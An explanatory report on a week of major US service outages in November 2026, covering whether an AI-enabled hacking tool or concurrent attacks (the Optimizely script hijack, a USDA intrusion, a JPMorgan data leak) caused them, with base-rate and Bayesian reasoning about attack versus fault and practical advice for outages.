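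But the same traffic makes ARTEX fairly easy to notice afterwards. The FBI warned that the tool moves too fast for defenders to respond in time, but did not say it was hard to detect. Engineers and FBI staff were already searching the failed systems, and the FBI had just compiled a guide to the traces ARTEX leaves. Investigators would therefore have been more likely to discover an attack that used ARTEX than an intrusion by a patient spy. They could still have missed an attacker who had altered the tool to disguise it.

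For the Microsoft and FAA outages, the strongest evidence is what investigators found in the affected systems. Microsoft's July defect and the FAA's botched installation explain those two failures without ARTEX. The closest overlap between a known ARTEX campaign and an outage is the ConnectWise attack, which involved Microsoft 365, the service that failed on 12 November. But the attackers were trying to get into individual customers' accounts. Breaking into many accounts could let them steal a great deal, but it would not give them control of the service itself.

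ARTEX is also an unlikely cause of the NSA's failure. The FBI described it as good at finding neglected systems connected to the internet, such as supplier portals and old applications. NSANet is cut off from the internet, so the tool would be of no use until an attacker had found some other way in.

ARTEX is harder to rule out at Chase because the bank has published little about its outage and attackers had already used the tool against South Korean banks. But those attackers stole customers' data, and by early December nobody had reported a similar theft from Chase. Only the date suggests that ARTEX was involved in the United and Apple outages.

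ARTEX could have contributed indirectly, without anyone using it against the systems that failed. Tools like it add to the pressure to patch quickly. The advisory also recommended changes to how people sign in and what they can access, and a mistake in such a change could lock out customers or staff. An organization that read the advisory on Friday might have made changes over the weekend and had an outage on Monday. Nobody has reported this happening, and it couldn't explain Microsoft's failure, which began the day before the advisory came out.

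### The announcement of 5 December

Three weeks later, the FBI issued a second warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). The bureau reported that hackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. It called ARTEX "one example of a broader shift" toward largely automated attacks and told organizations to read the announcement alongside the November advisory.

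The announcement gives updated technical advice, including how to tell ARTEX from other AI hacking tools. The FBI did not identify the targeted agencies or the people responsible, and it announced no arrests or charges, as Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. ThreatRoundup adds that the FBI gave no count of incidents. According to the same article, people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, so the announcement does not support the idea that an AI acting on its own took down the FAA.

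The FBI did not mention the November outages when it described these campaigns. Skinner noted that the warning came weeks after the outages, but also that officials had blamed most of the disruptions on technical problems.

A campaign that began in October could still have been under way from 12 to 17 November, so hackers were probably attacking some American organizations with AI while Microsoft's email was down. If investigators had since traced one of the outages to ARTEX, the announcement would have been a natural place to report it. But the FBI named no victims, so the fact that it didn't mention Microsoft, Chase and the others is only slight evidence that it had found no link.

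## The confirmed attacks of the same days

Hackers did attack American organizations during the week of the outages. On Monday 16 November, while Chase customers had trouble reaching their money, someone was using the software company Optimizely to plant malicious code on well-known websites. The same day, staff at the US Department of Agriculture learned of a security breach there. On Thursday, journalists reported that a gang had published the contact details of thousands of wealthy JPMorgan Chase customers.

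### How the Optimizely attack worked

Companies use Optimizely to compare different versions of a web page. A shop might show half of its visitors a green "buy" button and the other half a red one, then keep whichever brings in more sales. The shop adds a line to its website that tells each visitor's browser to fetch and run a small program from Optimizely, called a snippet. It can then start new tests without changing its website again.

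Each snippet has an optional space for the customer's own code. *Your website can be changed without anyone touching it* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the attacker added a few lines there and left the rest of the file unchanged. These lines made the browser fetch a second program from a server that the attacker controlled. Browsers ran the snippet as usual because it still came from Optimizely.

This was a supply-chain attack, like the one on ConnectWise's customers. Visitors to the websites of the BBC, CNN and Zoom received the malicious code, although the attacker hadn't needed to break into any of those companies. Researchers at the security firm Cynet captured the code on CNN and Zoom pages. They also said that a site could deliver the code without a breach of its own systems, according to The Hacker News' *Hijacked Optimizely Scripts Served Card Skimmer and iOS Exploit Kits* (2026). Optimizely's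 website and login page also carried the code.

A website can limit this kind of damage by giving browsers a list of the addresses they may load code from. *Attackers Used Optimizely to A/B Test Malware on Top Websites* (Krebs, 2026) reports that 68 of the affected sites had no such list and only 24 had one strict enough to block the malicious program completely. Scott Helme, the security researcher who documented the attack, complains in *Reflecting on the Optimizely Incident and Why We Keep Failing* (2026) that companies carefully review the code they put on their own servers, then let visitors' browsers run whatever a supplier sends.

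### What the code tried to steal

The second program, which Helme describes in *World's Largest Brands Infected With Malware Via Optimizely* (2026), was a kit of several tools. One replaced cryptocurrency addresses, which work like account numbers, with the attacker's own, so that payments would go to the attacker. Others copied payment card details, took screenshots and stole cookies, the small files that keep people signed in to websites. On iPhones and iPads, the code could also load two hacking kits, Coruna and DarkSword, which can take over an outdated device when its owner merely opens a web page.

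The attacker was still developing the program while it ran. The first version, from 08:10 GMT, only swapped cryptocurrency addresses. Krebs reports that the attacker rebuilt the program 26 times during the day.

The known theft was small for an attack that reached so many people. Greig (2026), in *Website management platform Optimizely confirms hackers put malicious code into customer sites*, reports that investigators traced at least $7,000 through the blockchain, the public record of cryptocurrency payments. Krebs puts the figure at about $7,500. The real losses could be much larger, because Helme could not count stolen cards, cookies and screenshots.

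The attacker had put the code on 32 banking and finance websites, but not every card payment was at risk. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told Greig that the code could read only card forms that the sites had built themselves. Many shops instead use a payment company's form, which sits in a separate frame that this code couldn't reach. Helme's company did not report any iPhones that the attacker had taken over, according to The Hacker News. Zoom turned Optimizely off as a precaution and found no sign of harm to customer data, and IKEA was still investigating on Tuesday, according to ABC News' *Optimizely reports 'security incident' that involved malware in customer's digital products* (2026).

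Helme thought everyone had been lucky. He imagined the attacker posting a false report of a nuclear strike on the BBC's website. The attacker could presumably also have blanked the pages, which would have looked like simultaneous outages at 178 organizations. But the attacker needed people to keep using the websites in order to steal card numbers and divert payments, so the attack that reached the most organizations that week left their services running.

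### Discovery and removal

Helme published his findings through Report URI, a company that monitors the scripts websites run. He checked 1,611 Optimizely snippets and found malicious code in 188 of them, belonging to 178 organizations. One organization can run several websites, so the number of affected websites may be higher than the 178 given in some news reports. The true number of organizations is probably higher too, because Helme could check only the snippets he had found in time.

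He first saw the code in the BBC's snippet at 04:21 GMT on Monday. An archived copy from two hours earlier was clean. The attacker changed Zoom's snippet at 11:20, so Zoom's visitors were at risk for less time than the BBC's. Optimizely began a mass clean-up at about 20:40, more than 16 hours after he first saw the code. At 20:56, 169 snippets still carried it, and by 21:52 only the snippet of the British telecoms company TalkTalk did.

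Helme didn't know how the attacker had edited the projects of so many unrelated customers. On Monday evening in the United States, Optimizely announced that someone had exploited a vulnerability and that it had fixed it. By the next day the company had traced the attack to a flaw in its sign-up process, Southern (2026) reported in *Optimizely Says Attacker Used A Signup Flaw To Inject Malware*.

Intruder's *CVE-2026-132224* (2026) reproduces the official description of the flaw, which is only that Optimizely mishandled account sign-ups. A flaw of this kind might, for example, let a stranger join a customer's account without the customer's approval. On 24 November, CISA added the Optimizely flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to have used.

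Report URI sells protection against this kind of attack and sponsors Helme's personal blog, and his account of the incident also advertises its product. His claim that the product would have exposed the attack should therefore be treated with caution. There is less reason to doubt the attack itself, because Optimizely confirmed it despite having an incentive to play it down. The figure of 178 depends more on Report URI, but the company published the full list, so any organization could check whether it belonged there.

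### Whether AI was involved

None of the published evidence shows that the Optimizely attacker used AI. Speaking about hackers in general, Helme told Krebs that once attackers can run code on a website, they only need to be able to write a script that does what they want, and "Now with AI that's not a problem anymore." The 26 rebuilds of a program in one day might have been done with an AI coding tool or by a human programmer making small changes.

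Helme found an earlier tool from the same attacker on Turkish websites in September. Between 13 and 16 November, the attacker used scripts from three other suppliers to reach more sites, including those of Fox Sports and the *Sydney Morning Herald*. The unnamed FBI official who saw no link between ARTEX and the outages also saw none between ARTEX and Optimizely.

### The Agriculture Department intrusion

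The intrusion at the Agriculture Department did lead to an outage. On Monday 16 November, the branch that handles farm loans and payments told staff about a security breach involving its mapping, payment and contracting systems, according to a source cited in ABC News' *USDA hit with cyberattack* (2026). Those systems would stay off until further notice.

The public learned of the breach at the U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA) on Thursday, when *USDA grapples with security breach as IT staff take multiple systems offline* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported on an internal email about a "security incident". It wasn't clear who was responsible or whether they had taken any data. The same day, the department told employees that hackers had accessed the system for paying farmers, according to an NBC News report cited in Xinhua's *U.S. Department of Agriculture hit by cyberattack this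 week* (2026).

Henderson (2026) reports in *USDA Cyberattack Hits System That Pays Farmers, Officials Say* that the USDA reset every database password and that its loan and aid tools were offline for days. Raw Story's *Mysterious 'security incident' hits Trump agency as tech meltdowns pile up* (2026) reports that the shutdown also affected crop insurance payments. By Friday the disruption seemed to be in its fifth day. Ryan Marquardt of the Iowa Farmers Union told ABC News that the timing was bad because farmers had crops and animals to sell, loans to repay and accounts to finish before the end of the year.

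Staff took the systems offline, presumably to contain the intrusion and find out what the hackers had done. The hackers may not have switched anything off themselves, but the intrusion was still the root cause, because staff would otherwise have left the systems running. At least one cyberattack therefore did disrupt a service that week.

There may have been a second such case. On 19 November, the email news site SMTPedia, which published Touil (2026), *Optimizely Script Hijack*, also carried the headline "N-able Confirms Server Breach Behind Mail Assure and SpamExperts Outage". N-able is a software company, and businesses use Mail Assure and SpamExperts to filter their email. The headline doesn't give the date of the outage, which could have begun after 17 November.

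The Agriculture Department's systems were still down on Wednesday, when Clayton, Raia and Mullin told Congress they had found no sign of hackers behind the outages. They were answering questions about publicly known failures, which didn't include the department's, so the intrusion doesn't contradict their testimony. But people who heard Raia rule out malicious activity in "any of the incidents" could easily have concluded that hackers hadn't disrupted any federal service. It is unclear whether the three men knew about the intrusion when they testified.

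After the news broke, Richard Fordyce, the department's under secretary in charge of the farm programs, told reporters that the outage was a "cyberthreat" and not a "software update". His wording suggests he knew that other organizations had been blaming software updates that week.

Nobody has publicly identified the intruders, so there is no good evidence about whether they used AI. The FBI's 5 December announcement doesn't name the agencies that hackers had targeted with AI, so it is unclear whether the Agriculture Department was among them.

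### The JPMorgan customer data leak

On Thursday 19 November, three days after the Chase outage, news sites reported that a ransomware gang calling itself nOn had published around 16,000 email addresses of JPMorgan Chase customers. Matthews (2026) reported in *Hackers Leak Data on Thousands of JPMorgan's Richest Customers* that the gang also released phone numbers and account IDs. The data seemed to come from the program for the bank's Reserve credit card, which is offered by invitation to people who usually have at least $10 million under the bank's management. Radauskas (2026) warned in *Hacker leaks details of JPMorgan's ultra-wealthy cardholders* that criminals could use the addresses to send these customers convincing fake emails.

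The data theft could have happened well before the outage, although both involved the same bank and the leak became news in the same week, on 19 November. The bank gave no date for the theft and didn't name the companies involved, according to Inquisitr's *JPMorgan Chase says vendor attack may have exposed 'customer names'* (2026). Gangs often hold stolen data for some time while they try to extract a ransom.

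The bank said the attackers had targeted outside companies that provide services to it and had taken "certain marketing data". A marketing company needs a list of customers but not access to the bank's payment systems, so breaking into one would give an attacker no obvious way to stop payments between Chase and Wells Fargo. The bank also told Newsweek that there was "no connection" to the disruption earlier in the week.

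The bank's claim that the outage and the leak were unrelated is plausible, because they involved different systems and did different kinds of harm. But the bank had explained its outage in two words, and its first description of the leak mentioned names and email addresses while leaving out the phone numbers and account IDs.

### What the attacks left behind

The Optimizely attack left evidence that people outside the company could examine. Anyone with copies of a snippet from before and after the attack could compare them and find the added lines. The transfers of stolen cryptocurrency to the attacker also left a public record. At JPMorgan, the stolen data was the evidence. Outsiders had less evidence at the Agriculture Department, but they could see that staff had shut down systems and reset passwords.

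The outages left different evidence from the attacks. Microsoft found a defect that had been in its software since July, and the FAA found two of its own sites flooding the network. None of the explanations for the six outages mentions malicious code, missing money or a ransom demand. That is only weak evidence against an attack at Chase or United, because their explanations were so short that they could have left out such details.

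The repairs also offer clues to the causes, because engineers usually choose a repair that fits what they think went wrong. Optimizely told Krebs that it had ended active sessions and reset access for affected accounts, which locks out an intruder with a stolen login. Resetting passwords would not have fixed Microsoft's frozen gateways. The FAA's engineers blocked the sites in Arkansas and Texas and changed a setting on other routers, which made sense if those machines were malfunctioning but would not have kept out someone with a stolen password.

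It is also harder for a company to hide an attack in its repairs than in its statements. An organization that resets every password has to tell many people to choose new ones, and some will ask why. If Apple or Chase had done this on the day of its outage, journalists would probably have found out. A company could still reset a few engineers' accounts without anyone else noticing.

This comparison is limited because it includes only attacks that somebody noticed. The Optimizely attacker had to send malicious code to the public to steal from it, and the gang that stole JPMorgan's data wanted attention. A government saboteur would try to avoid notice and leave much less evidence. Someone like Helme also couldn't see evidence of an attack inside the NSA's classified network, so the lack of public traces there is very weak evidence against one. The comparison is more useful for the FAA, where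 investigators from several organizations examined the equipment itself.

The way the attacks became public gives some support to people who distrust official accounts. Optimizely posted its notice about two hours after Helme published his findings. The Agriculture Department's staff knew about the breach on Monday, but the public found out only on Thursday, partly through an internal email. JPMorgan issued its statement on the day the leak was in the news. It isn't clear that any of the three would have gone public so soon without this pressure, which fits Andriani's argument that organizations have an incentive to keep attacks quiet.

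But the secrets didn't last long. News of the Agriculture Department intrusion came out within three days, although the department gets much less scrutiny than Microsoft or Chase, where journalists were already looking for signs of an intrusion.

### Whether the attacks make the outages more suspicious

The people who attacked Optimizely are unlikely to have caused the outages as well, even though they were active in the same period. Microsoft's email failed four days before the malicious code appeared in the BBC's snippet. The code ran in website visitors' browsers, so it had no direct route to Microsoft's gateways or the FAA's routers.

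Chase is a slightly better candidate because its outage happened on the same day. In theory, the attacker could have stolen a cookie from a bank employee who visited an infected website, then used it to get into a work account. But they would have had to do this within hours, find a way from that account to the payment systems, and then break those systems without taking any money. That would be very odd for someone who had spent the day rewriting a program to steal small amounts of cryptocurrency.

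The attacker found one flaw at one supplier, so as a measure of how busy hackers were that week, the incident is closer to one attack than to 178. Counting it as 178 strengthens the appearance of a looser argument, that so many attacks were happening that one of them probably caused an outage, more than it should.

Knowing that hackers are active also matters less once someone has found the cause of a particular failure. A family whose kitchen floods on the night of a burglary next door might reasonably suspect the burglars, but they would have much less reason to after a plumber finds a corroded pipe. Microsoft and the FAA have found the causes of their outages, so the attacks elsewhere should hardly change anyone's view of those two failures.

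The Agriculture Department intrusion is more relevant to the outages with little published evidence, because hackers did cause a government outage that week. Someone who suspected an attack at Chase, United or the NSA could argue that staff there had also found an intruder and switched systems off. United's applications were back after 30 minutes, which is very little time to investigate a break-in, whereas the Agriculture Department needed days. The NSA's network reportedly worked on and off, which sounds more like a fault than a deliberate shutdown, though staff might have been disconnecting parts of it in turn.

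Chase's public statement is the main obstacle to the theory that it switched off its own systems because of an intruder. A precautionary shutdown could just about be described as a "technical issue", but Chase reported a "software bug", which would be false if an intruder had prompted the shutdown. The bank could have lied, but it would have been taking a serious risk with regulators and investors to hide something that its own staff and the FBI would probably know.

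## What to assume first when a service fails

Most people have to judge the cause of an outage before anyone has examined the failed machines. People who have followed many outages tend to assume a fault until there is evidence of an attack. That assumption was correct for the Microsoft and FAA outages in November 2026, but it is reliable only if attacks rarely cause outages, and AI may be making such attacks more common.

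### Who advises assuming a fault

After a big outage, one of the first questions people ask is "is it cyber?" The answer is "almost always, no", according to Whittaker (2026) in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*. Whittaker has reported on cybersecurity for more than ten years and remembers only a handful of days when an attack disrupted services across much of the internet.

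In October 2016, a denial-of-service attack overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and people couldn't reach Reddit or Spotify. The next year, North Korea used leaked US hacking tools to spread ransomware around the world. Both attacks hit many organizations at once, as people feared was happening in November 2026. But both were soon identified as attacks, because junk traffic was pouring into Dyn and ransom demands appeared on victims' screens. Whittaker blames the more ordinary failures on decades of underinvestment in old systems.

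Bruce Schneier, a security expert who lectures at Harvard, was even more confident. On the day Apple's services and the NSA's network failed, he said there "seems to be no malfeasance at all" and called it a "bad luck week", according to TMZ's *Harvard Lecturer Bruce Schneier Says Recent Outages Aren't Cyberattacks* (2026). He attributed the outages to companies saving money by cutting the spare capacity that would keep a service running when one part breaks.

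Schneier was probably relying mostly on experience, because the FAA did not give Congress its detailed account until two weeks later. He was right about Microsoft and very probably right about the FAA. But he overstated the consensus when he said that nobody in cybersecurity believed the online theories. Sean Wiswesser, who advises companies on security, said the next morning that it was too early to rule out an attack.

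### How often attacks cause outages

The *base rate* is how often something happens in general, before anyone considers the details of a case. A doctor who sees a patient with a cough thinks of a cold before tuberculosis because colds are much more common.

Most network outages happen because someone misconfigured equipment or software, according to data from the Uptime Institute, which studies data center failures. *AT&T outage was "not a cyber attack"* (Axios, 2024) cited the data in covering an outage on AT&T's phone network. Many customers suspected hackers, but AT&T thought the likely cause was a misconfiguration. Axios partly blamed films and television for making people think of hackers first.

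Even engineers inside a failing company can make this mistake. Cloudflare, which protects websites from denial-of-service attacks, had a large outage in November 2025. Its staff first suspected such an attack, partly because the company's status page, which ran on separate systems, happened to fail at the same time. The cause was a database change. Analysts at the research firm Gartner called it an operational error and thought it fitted the pattern of earlier outages at large cloud companies, according to Cyber Daily's *Cloudflare outage due to outdated tech, expert says* (2025).

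Someone who knows the base rate can make a reasonable guess without inside information. On the day of a Verizon outage in January 2026, Hochstein predicted in *Verizon outage report predictions* (2026) that planned maintenance would turn out to have contributed. He said he knew nothing about what had happened and wasn't a network engineer. He based the prediction on the last four major telecom outages he had read about.

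These base rates have weaknesses. Organizations often investigate their own outages, and some would rather report a mistake than an intrusion, so the true share of attacks may be higher than the recorded share. Axios was writing in early 2024, before criminals had tools like ARTEX. Four telecom outages are also a small sample.

### How evidence should change the estimate

Suppose hackers cause 5 percent of outages. This figure and the others in the two examples below are invented to show how much a single piece of evidence can matter.

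In a hypothetical set of 10,000 outages, hackers caused 500 and faults caused 9,500. Engineers had been changing the failed system just before 70 percent of the faults (6,650) and 10 percent of the attacks (50). If engineers had been changing a system just before it failed, the chance that the cause was an attack is therefore 50 in 6,700, or about 0.7 percent.

Now suppose a credible ransom demand follows 60 percent of attacks and 0.2 percent of faults. That makes 300 attacks and 19 faults with such a demand, so the chance that one of these outages is an attack is 300 in 319, or about 94 percent.

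The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 5 percent chance is odds of 1 to 19. The change is seven times likelier under a fault, so it lowers the odds to 1 to 133. The ransom demand is 300 times likelier under an attack, so it raises them to 300 to 19. This method is called Bayes' rule:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if there was an attack ÷ chance of the evidence if there was a fault)*

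In practice, the hard part is judging how strong the evidence is. Microsoft, the FAA, the NSA and Apple all reported some kind of change or maintenance, but large organizations are changing something almost all the time. If a bank updates one of its thousands of programs every few minutes, a change will be under way during every attack as well as every fault, so learning about it should not alter anyone's estimate of which one occurred. A change is evidence of a fault only if it involves the part that failed.

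The FAA's case easily passes this test because the flood came from a device that a technician had just installed. Apple's passes if the company was right that an update caused its outage. The NSA said only that the disruption happened "during scheduled routine maintenance", which gives the timing but not the cause (quoted in ABC News, *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears*, 2026).

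A ransom demand can mislead people too. Nothing suggests that the gang that leaked JPMorgan customers' data three days after Chase's outage had touched the payment systems, though the leak might look like the 94 percent case. A demand is strong evidence that an attack caused an outage only if the gang can show that it controlled the systems that failed. A stranger's claim of credit on X is much weaker evidence. If such a claim were three times as likely after an attack as after a fault, it would raise the chance of an attack from 5 percent to only about 14 percent.

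People can also easily count the same evidence twice. If Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin was relying on what Chase had told his department, his near-certainty that there had been no attack added little evidence beyond the bank's own statement.

### Six failures in six days

Many people doubted that the outages were accidents because they happened so close together. In *FAA, NSA, Banks, Apple Pay, Outages*, Sellers (2026) quotes Ian Fleming's line that three times is "enemy action", then counts about eight failures in six days and asks what the odds are.

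If outages are independent and happen at a steady average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the answer. When the average number in a period is λ, the chance of exactly *k* is:

*P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!*

If major outages happen once a week on average, the expected number in six days is 6/7, or about 0.86. The chance of at least six in any given six days is then about 0.03 percent, or 1 in 3,800. At three a week, the chance is about 5 percent. Six failures in six days are therefore either very unlikely or only mildly unusual, depending on how bad an outage has to be to count as major.

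Sellers's count of eight outages includes the payroll supplier Workday and Marriott's website and app. If outages average one a week, the chance of at least eight in six days is only about 1 in 300,000. But people go wrong when they count failures like Marriott's in the frightening week and leave them out of ordinary weeks, when there are also many. If outages of that size average five a week, the chance is about 7 percent.

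Published counts of outages vary widely. Cisco's ThousandEyes service, which monitors internet providers and cloud companies, recorded between 199 and 386 network outages a week worldwide in early 2026, according to *386 global outages in one week* (2026). Downdetector, which uses a stricter definition, counted four large outages in the week ending on 17 November, and two weeks in the previous year had more. Nield (2026), in *'Plan for more disruption, not less'*, calls the November week the worst for tech outages in 13 years.

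The figure of 1 in 3,800 also applies only to six days chosen in advance. People noticed 12 to 17 November because so much had failed, and they would have been just as alarmed by a similar run in March. At one major outage a week, the chance that some six-day stretch in a given year contains at least six outages is about 7 percent. Chance alone would therefore produce such a run about once every 14 years, which is close to Nield's 13.

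A small chance of coincidence isn't enough to show an attack, because a coordinated attack on six large organizations is also very unlikely. Suppose such a campaign takes place in 1 of every 10,000 six-day periods, or about once in 160 years, and always causes at least six major outages. If the only alternative is a coincidence with a chance of 1 in 3,800, the chance that a campaign caused the outages is about 27 percent. If the coincidence has a 5 percent chance, that falls to about 0.2 percent. The campaign rate is invented, but the comparison shows how much the conclusion depends on the definition of a major outage.

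All these calculations assume that outages are independent, but outages probably aren't, even in ordinary times. ThousandEyes' count jumped by 62 percent in the last week of February, probably from about 240 to 386. If those outages had been independent, the weekly count would typically have differed from its average by only about 15, so chance alone could hardly explain the jump. Something must sometimes make many networks fail together, such as a fault at a provider they all use.

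A cluster of failures too large to be chance must have a common cause, but not necessarily an attacker. The rush to install patches could make failures more likely at many organizations in the same month. People may also have noticed more failures because they were looking for them, as Whittaker's title suggests. Marriott's sign-in trouble would have attracted much less attention in a quiet week.

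Coincidence is meant to explain only the timing of the failures. Microsoft's engineers found a defect that explains why the email failed, whatever else broke that week. Some people still find the appeal to coincidence evasive. In *Six Days in November*, Grech (2026) accepts that failures cluster but writes that coincidence "is not an explanation. It is a decision not to look." He is right that investigators should not stop at coincidence. He also rejects the theory that a foreign enemy was responsible, and notes that every organization that published a cause had found it internally.

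### Whether AI has changed the odds

The practice of first assuming a fault rather than an attack comes from years when hacking took more skill and time than it does now. If AI has made attacks much more common, the old base rate of attacks may be too low.

There is good evidence that attacks have increased. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency did not think they were a new kind of attack.

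Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, and many of the breaches may have involved AI.

If attacks that cause outages had also become eight times as common while faults had not increased, the chance that hackers caused a given outage would rise from 5 percent to about 30 percent. A fault would still be the better guess, but that chance is too high to rule out an attack comfortably. If engineers had been changing the failed system, as in the earlier example, the chance would fall back to about 6 percent.

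The real rise in that chance is probably much smaller, because Japan's figures count breaches, and most breaches don't stop a service from working. AI has probably increased faults too, through the rush to patch. If faults had doubled while disruptive attacks rose eightfold, the chance would be about 17 percent. If both had doubled, it would still be 5 percent.

The week of the outages gives a very rough check on the 5 percent figure. Hochstein's list of that week's incidents has nine failures, and the one at the Agriculture Department makes ten. Hackers are known to have caused one of the ten. The sample is tiny, and the count depends on the brief explanations from Chase and United being true, but it suggests the figure may now be somewhat low.

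Attackers may also learn from the accidents. In *Tech outages are “gentle” compared to what could come* (Backus, 2026), Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official who teaches at Vanderbilt University, agreed that every failure that week was an accident but warned that adversaries would try to cause the same kinds of failure deliberately. The FAA has publicly explained to Congress how one device in Arkansas disrupted air traffic across the country. If the FAA doesn't fix the weakness, investigators should be quicker to suspect an attack if a similar failure happens next year.

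### Signs that should change the assumption

*Attack or Outage?* (2026), from the newsletter Digitally Literate, compares watching for a cyberattack to watching a hurricane. People who have been through a few storms look for particular signs, such as an evacuation order, and don't panic at every dark cloud. The newsletter suggests five signs of a large attack: changing explanations, a joint warning from federal agencies, altered systems, a shared supplier behind several outages, and failures that reach essential services such as hospitals.

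These signs differ a lot in strength. The table includes them along with three others.

| Sign | How strongly it points to an attack | How it could appear without one |
|---|---|---|
| Altered records, missing money or settings that nobody on the staff changed | Strongly | A software bug can corrupt records, and staff can forget what they changed |
| A ransom demand with proof that the gang controlled the failed systems | Strongly | The gang may be using data from an older theft |
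| A joint warning that names the attacker or method and links it to these outages | Strongly | Agencies may misjudge early evidence |
| Password resets for everyone, or systems that staff keep offline for days | Moderately | Staff may be cautious, or the repair may be slow |
| A surge of unfamiliar outside traffic before the failure | Moderately | A news event may bring in many new visitors |
| An explanation that keeps changing | Weakly | Engineers learn more as they investigate |
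| One supplier behind several outages | Weakly | The supplier may have had a fault |
| Failures that reach hospitals, water or power | Weakly | Essential services use ordinary software too |

Altered systems are the most useful of the newsletter's five signs, because most faults stop a system rather than change its settings in a way that benefits or amuses someone. In the October attack on French supermarkets, refrigerators heated to as much as 122°F (50°C) and freezers went into defrost mode. A fault might do this in one shop, but it would be strange for this to happen in hundreds of shops overnight.

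Treating a changed explanation as a sign of an attack would have caused a false alarm about Microsoft, which revised its account twice as its engineers learned more. A change is more worrying when a company first blames a software bug and later admits to an intrusion, because its first account was either wrong or dishonest.

Federal warnings also need careful reading. The FBI's ARTEX advisory named a method of attack and came out during the week of the outages, but the FBI did not link the two. On 5 November, five US agencies had issued a joint warning about attacks on industrial refrigeration, according to Digitally Literate. The joint warning was a good reason to suspect hackers if a supermarket's freezers failed, but it was not relevant to Outlook.

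Other signs should make people more confident that the cause is a fault, such as the service recovering as soon as engineers reverse a recent change. Someone would still have to check who made that change.

### The cost of each mistake

Mistaking a fault for an attack can prolong an outage. Engineers might disconnect healthy systems to keep out an imaginary intruder, or spend hours searching for stolen passwords while a bad update stays in place. Customers might rush to withdraw cash. The most dangerous mistake would be for a government to retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

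Mistaking an attack for a fault can be much worse for the organization. Engineers who restart a hacked server may erase evidence held in its memory. If they restore the service but leave the intruder with a working password, the intruder can break it again. Other organizations targeted by the same attacker may also get no warning.

An organization can therefore reasonably prepare for an attack even if it thinks a fault is more likely. Suppose that overlooking an attack would do 20 times as much harm as taking an unnecessary precaution. The precaution is then worth taking if the chance of an attack is more than 1 in 21 (about 4.8 percent). For a bank that starts with an estimate of 5 percent, the precaution is barely worth taking.

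Some precautions are justified by a smaller chance of attack than others. Copying the logs before restarting a server takes very little effort, so it makes sense even when the chance of an attack is below 1 percent. Shutting down every payment system would hurt millions of customers, so a bank would want much stronger evidence of an attack before doing it.

### What to do during an outage

Customers can do little to find the cause and seldom need to know it right away. Digitally Literate advises them to "wait for the second explanation, and notice who gives it." The first statement often comes from a press office that knows only that something is broken. A later one may include what the engineers found, and it is more convincing from someone with access to the machines and no reason to protect the company.

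Scammers can exploit the confusion in the meantime. A text message telling customers to "verify" their account to restore access is very tempting when their banking app has just stopped working. The newsletter recommends going to the company's site or calling its number directly instead of using the link in the message. Customers should also check whether a delayed payment has gone through before sending it again.

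Most preparation works equally well for faults and attacks. Laura Loomer's suggestion to keep cash on hand is good advice in either case. Digitally Literate also suggests a paper list of phone numbers, printed copies of prescriptions and insurance policies, a charged power bank, and a few days of food, water and medication. An expert in ABC News' *Cybersecurity expert shares why people should have a 'digital disaster plan'* (2026) also recommended planning ahead.

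People can make intrusions less likely with a password manager and two-step login, especially for email, because anyone who gets into an email account can use it to reset other passwords. They should also keep installing updates on their phones and computers. An update may occasionally break something, but many fix flaws that attackers already know about.

In the first hour, operators should save their logs, stop making unrelated changes and look at what changed just before the failure. If a recent change seems responsible and is safe to reverse, reversing it is usually the quickest test. Security staff can search for an intruder at the same time, so engineers can start repairs before the cause is known.

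Those teams also need a way to talk to each other that doesn't depend on the failed service. A company that coordinates emergencies over Microsoft Teams would have had trouble on 12 November. A list of phone numbers and an account with a second messaging service would have been enough for many companies.

Public statements should separate what the operator has found from what it expects to find. After its sign-in problems ended, Marriott said that its review had found "no indication that the disruption was cybersecurity-related", ABC News reported. Customers can tell from this that Marriott looked for an attack, and the company didn't claim more than its review could support. The statement would have been better if it had also explained what broke.
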